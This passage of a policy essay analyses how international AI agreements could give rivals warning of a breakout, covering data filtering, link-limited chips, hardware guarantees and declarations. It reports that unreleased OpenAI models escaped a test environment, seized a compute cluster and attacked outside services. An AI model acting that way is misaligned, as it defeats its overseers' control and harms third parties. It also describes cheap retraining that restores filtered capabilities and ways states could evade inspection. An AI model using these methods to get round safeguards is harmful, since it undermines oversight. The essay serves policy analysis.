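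To simulate an attack, the team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

That is a big improvement on earlier safeguards but a short delay for a state. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and expect good data to be the real obstacle. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense might stop a criminal but is unlikely to stop a government with its own laboratories.

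*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warned that further training might restore what filtering removes from biological models, and Maiwald and colleagues later measured the cost. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost ability took at most $80 worth of computing, even for the largest model. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, that is under 0.5% of the computing used in the original training. These models are tiny by current standards, so the delay has to be scaled up for larger ones. If the share were the same for the model in the case C example, which needs 10²⁷ operations to train, relearning would take about four hours on a million chips or 16 days on 10,000.

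The share may not be the same. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model handled medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Retraining restored the ability here too, but it took 13 times as much text as retraining a model that a leading method had made forget after training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need proportionally less retraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. A model may hold no information from the missing text and still learn it quickly, because related knowledge carries over.

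Filtering is poorly suited to all three cases. In case A, skill at attacking networks seems to grow out of general programming skill, which nobody can remove from a coding model. In case B, the planner needs secret intelligence that was never in the training data, and the armed forces supply it with each request. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gives no protection in that situation, since their filtered models answered well when the request included a passage containing the answer. In case C, the state trains a new model and chooses the data itself.

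A state that can train its own models can keep an unfiltered version and show inspectors the filtered one, so filtering gives a rival state almost no extra warning. It may still be worth doing because it is more useful against people who download or steal a model they could not have built.

### Chips that can serve but hardly train

Training needs much faster links between chips than serving customers does, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre's owner divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128. The chips in a group would keep their fast connections to each other, but the group's link to the outside would have capacity for customers' text and little more. Inspectors would need to see the cables but wouldn't need access to the code. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology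 would be enough.

In case C, the violator would first have to reconnect a million chips divided into nearly 8,000 groups. If the rewiring took three weeks (an assumption) and inspectors on site reported it within a day, the low estimate of the margin would improve from −60 days to −1 day. Most of that gain comes from earlier detection, because inspectors can see people laying cables. However, the owner could not use those chips for large training runs that the agreement would otherwise have allowed.

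The calculation assumes that training needs the fast links. This is doubtful for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a technical essay, concludes that limits on links might hardly slow this kind of training. It estimates that stricter checks could gain a year or more if governments introduced them early enough, though perhaps not once AI systems were inventing new training methods. The author at first doubted that engineers could develop such checks at short notice but later came to think they could.

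Scher and Thiergart also list training across many sites among the main difficulties. Limited links would probably still hinder pre-training, so a state might improve its declared model but struggle to build a much larger one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists open practical questions, such as how large a group of chips should be, how to detect tampering remotely, and how to replace broken chips securely.

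Limited links make no difference to the warning in cases A and B, because the design deliberately allows finished models to run and either violator needs only a finished model.

### Guarantees built into the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious plan, in which each AI chip would have a secure processor beside it in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed and block forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

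Governments could use the guarantees in two ways. In a verification agreement, the processors only report, which could cut detection time in case C to almost nothing but leaves the owner free to break the agreement at any time. In a ruleset agreement, the processors also block forbidden jobs, such as training above a certain size, and accept new rules only when all or most of the member states have signed them. A state that wanted to leave would have to produce unrestricted chips or defeat the protection, and breakout time would grow by however long that took.

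Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements resting on verification alone would become unstable if a state could do something decisive within hours of breaking the rules. The warning margin leads to the same conclusion, since no response is fast enough when breakout takes hours. In April 2025 they did not find such an act plausible. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened test network in a median of about 15 hours. A single undefended network is a much easier target than a country's power grid or nuclear forces, but governments would have to re-examine the assumption that a quick decisive act is implausible with every new generation of models.

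Aarne and Petrie expect verification agreements to be more stable than rulesets, as long as no decisive act is too fast for a rival to respond to. A government that catches its rival cheating can abandon a verification agreement the same day. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way around the protection could race ahead while the rules still restricted everyone else's chips, and it might be able to veto any change to those rules.

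Rivals would have to trust the same hardware, and each would suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it together, or fitting two processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match. They also want international staff in the factories and thorough tests on randomly chosen devices. If testers examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. None of this exists yet at scale. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that government and industry build a first fully verifiable data centre.

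The guarantees add little warning in cases A and B. A chip can count operations, but whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the result. The search for a software flaw, for example, is the same whether the owner means to repair the flaw or exploit it. A violator would also need to tamper with only a few chips to run or fine-tune a model secretly, compared with thousands to train one.

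### Limits set by a target breakout time

The negotiators of the Iran deal started from the amount of warning they wanted and worked back to limits on centrifuges and kilograms of uranium. A proposal published shortly before the US–China summit of September 2026 would do the same for AI. Governments would set limits so that a skilled and well-funded team needed at least two to three years to get from the permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, such as AI that improves itself without human help. This target leaves room for error, so that the true figure should still be at least one year. If someone discovered more efficient methods, governments would tighten the limits on models or chips to restore the target. The proposal also favours deleting the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6.

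This approach is attractive because it limits the quantity that matters. Unlike the pause that Gan models, a target would require governments to redo the calculation as the number of chips rises.

Meeting the target by removing chips alone would require large cuts. On Gan's square-root assumption, a government would have to give up three quarters of its chips to lengthen a one-year breakout time to two years, and almost 90% to lengthen it to three.

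Deleting weights is one of the few measures that could slow case A. A state without its best coding model would have to manage with a weaker one or train it again, which would take over a month in the case C example. But an inspector who watches the deletion can't know whether a copy exists elsewhere. Models with published weights would also remain available, and on cyber tasks the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models. Even deleting every copy would therefore set a violator back by roughly half a year at most, and the owner would lose a product its customers rely on.

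*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty with fixed limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the size of the run in the case C example, and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of peak speed would take more than six years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

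Fixed limits become less effective as algorithms improve. The full 2025 version of *An International Agreement* estimates that the size of cluster inspectors have to monitor falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to one chip in about two and a half years. The treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and expose some secrets to inspectors. The plan would also leave current models in use, so a state that already had a model capable of case A would keep it.

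AI that can do AI research could upset both kinds of limit. Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before that point because such systems might produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. Such systems might also find algorithms that make up for missing chips. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while in a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR, over 99% of the tasks are automated by 2032. Evidence that automation is already speeding up progress is mixed. Anthropic's benchmarks show faster improvement with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

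A three-year target is very hard to calibrate, and governments that agree on one could easily get only six months. Analysts have no equivalent of the production records for Iran's centrifuges, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists as an open research question how long it would take to build a data centre or reach a given capability from different starting points.

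### Declaring capabilities as well as uses

Along with its declaration of use, a state could disclose the results of tests on its models and how much computing power it has, and give notice before it trains or deploys a stronger model. These disclosures could let a rival start responding before any violation, though they would not slow a violator.

Published tests have already given warning in case A. The AI Security Institute published its test results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two years before that, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. Seven months after the April result, another company's model was breaking into a hardened network. A government that took the April result seriously had seven months to repair its software, far more than the one month that repairs take in the low estimate for case A. A declaration that the model wrote software for banks would have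 been true but would not have given this warning.

In case C, regular figures for computing power would let a rival update its estimate of the training time. In case B, test results would help much less than knowing what already runs on the military networks, but governments are especially reluctant to disclose that.

Disclosure exposes more secrets than a declaration of use does, mainly about unreleased models. A rival testing an unreleased model also has to know that it is the right one. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on chips that run only code both sides have approved. These could show that the tested weights are the same as the ones in use, without revealing the weights. But current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. The science of testing models is also immature, so a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

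IFP recommends starting with less sensitive information. American companies would publish data on how far they have automated their own research, and Congress would require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Officials would use the AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them.

The treaty could also require advance notice of withdrawal. Finke's four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. A government planning a surprise would give no notice, but that failure would itself be a violation.

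### Planning for no warning

None of these measures gives reliable warning in case A, or in case B when the armed forces can swap in a new model. A cautious government has to plan for having no warning.

Stronger defences shorten the response or make it unnecessary. If a government could repair its software within a week of an attack instead of a month, the low estimate in case A would improve from −31 days to −8 days. Only repairs made before the attack could improve it further. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic supported such repairs with $100 million in credits for members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations.

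IFP warns that in some fields the attacker may have a lasting advantage, because nobody can develop or deploy defences in time. But repairing software needs no treaty or trust, and it also keeps out criminals. The equivalent in case B is to move radars and launchers often enough that a target list soon goes out of date.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from covert interference with training runs to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. To make it less dangerous, they propose that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres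 far from cities and let other states see into them.

Sabotage could greatly shorten a rival's response in case C, where restarting its own training takes a month or two. If the rival noticed a 39-day training run after a week and needed another week to disrupt it, the disruption would come 25 days before the run was due to finish. In cases A and B there is no training run to disrupt.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would last. It is stable only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. They probably can as long as training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war as high. A state could easily misjudge what a rival is doing, since a data centre diverted to a forbidden training run looks much like one doing permitted work. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states will consider sabotage anyway,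 an agreed threshold is safer than one that each side has to guess.

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could prevent some of these mistakes at very little cost. An attack by an AI model may not be the work of a government. IFP reports that in July several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese ministry, the result would have looked much like case A. A call within hours, with technical details, might have stopped China from retaliating.

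The channel could also shorten detection time. A rival could ask about one odd sign, such as a cloud company suddenly turning customers away, instead of waiting for several to accumulate. A violator could lie to gain a few more days, so an answer is most useful when the rival can check part of it, for instance by asking the customers.

### What declarations of use still do

Finke considers an agreement in which states have no hardware for stopping each other's AI work. States would then comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. A specific declaration of use can make that damage more likely. A journalist or a spy can check a list of named customers, but it is hard to catch a state breaking a promise to keep AI under human control.

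How much a state loses politically by making a false statement depends on what it still wants from others. Finke notes that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other. Rivals most need a warning about a government that expects to win a war within weeks, but such a government will care much less about its reputation.

Declarations also make several other measures easier to use. Inspectors who limit the links between chips need to know which halls are supposed only to serve customers. An official who receives a call on the incident channel can answer faster with a current list of who runs which model. A list of civilian data centres might protect them from sabotage, but it would also give a violator a reason to hide its training there.

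A declaration would be worth more if it obliged the state to report any change of use in advance. An unreported change would then be a violation from the first day, even if the original declaration was true. The rival would only have to prove that the use changed, which is easier than proving what the state meant to do with the model.
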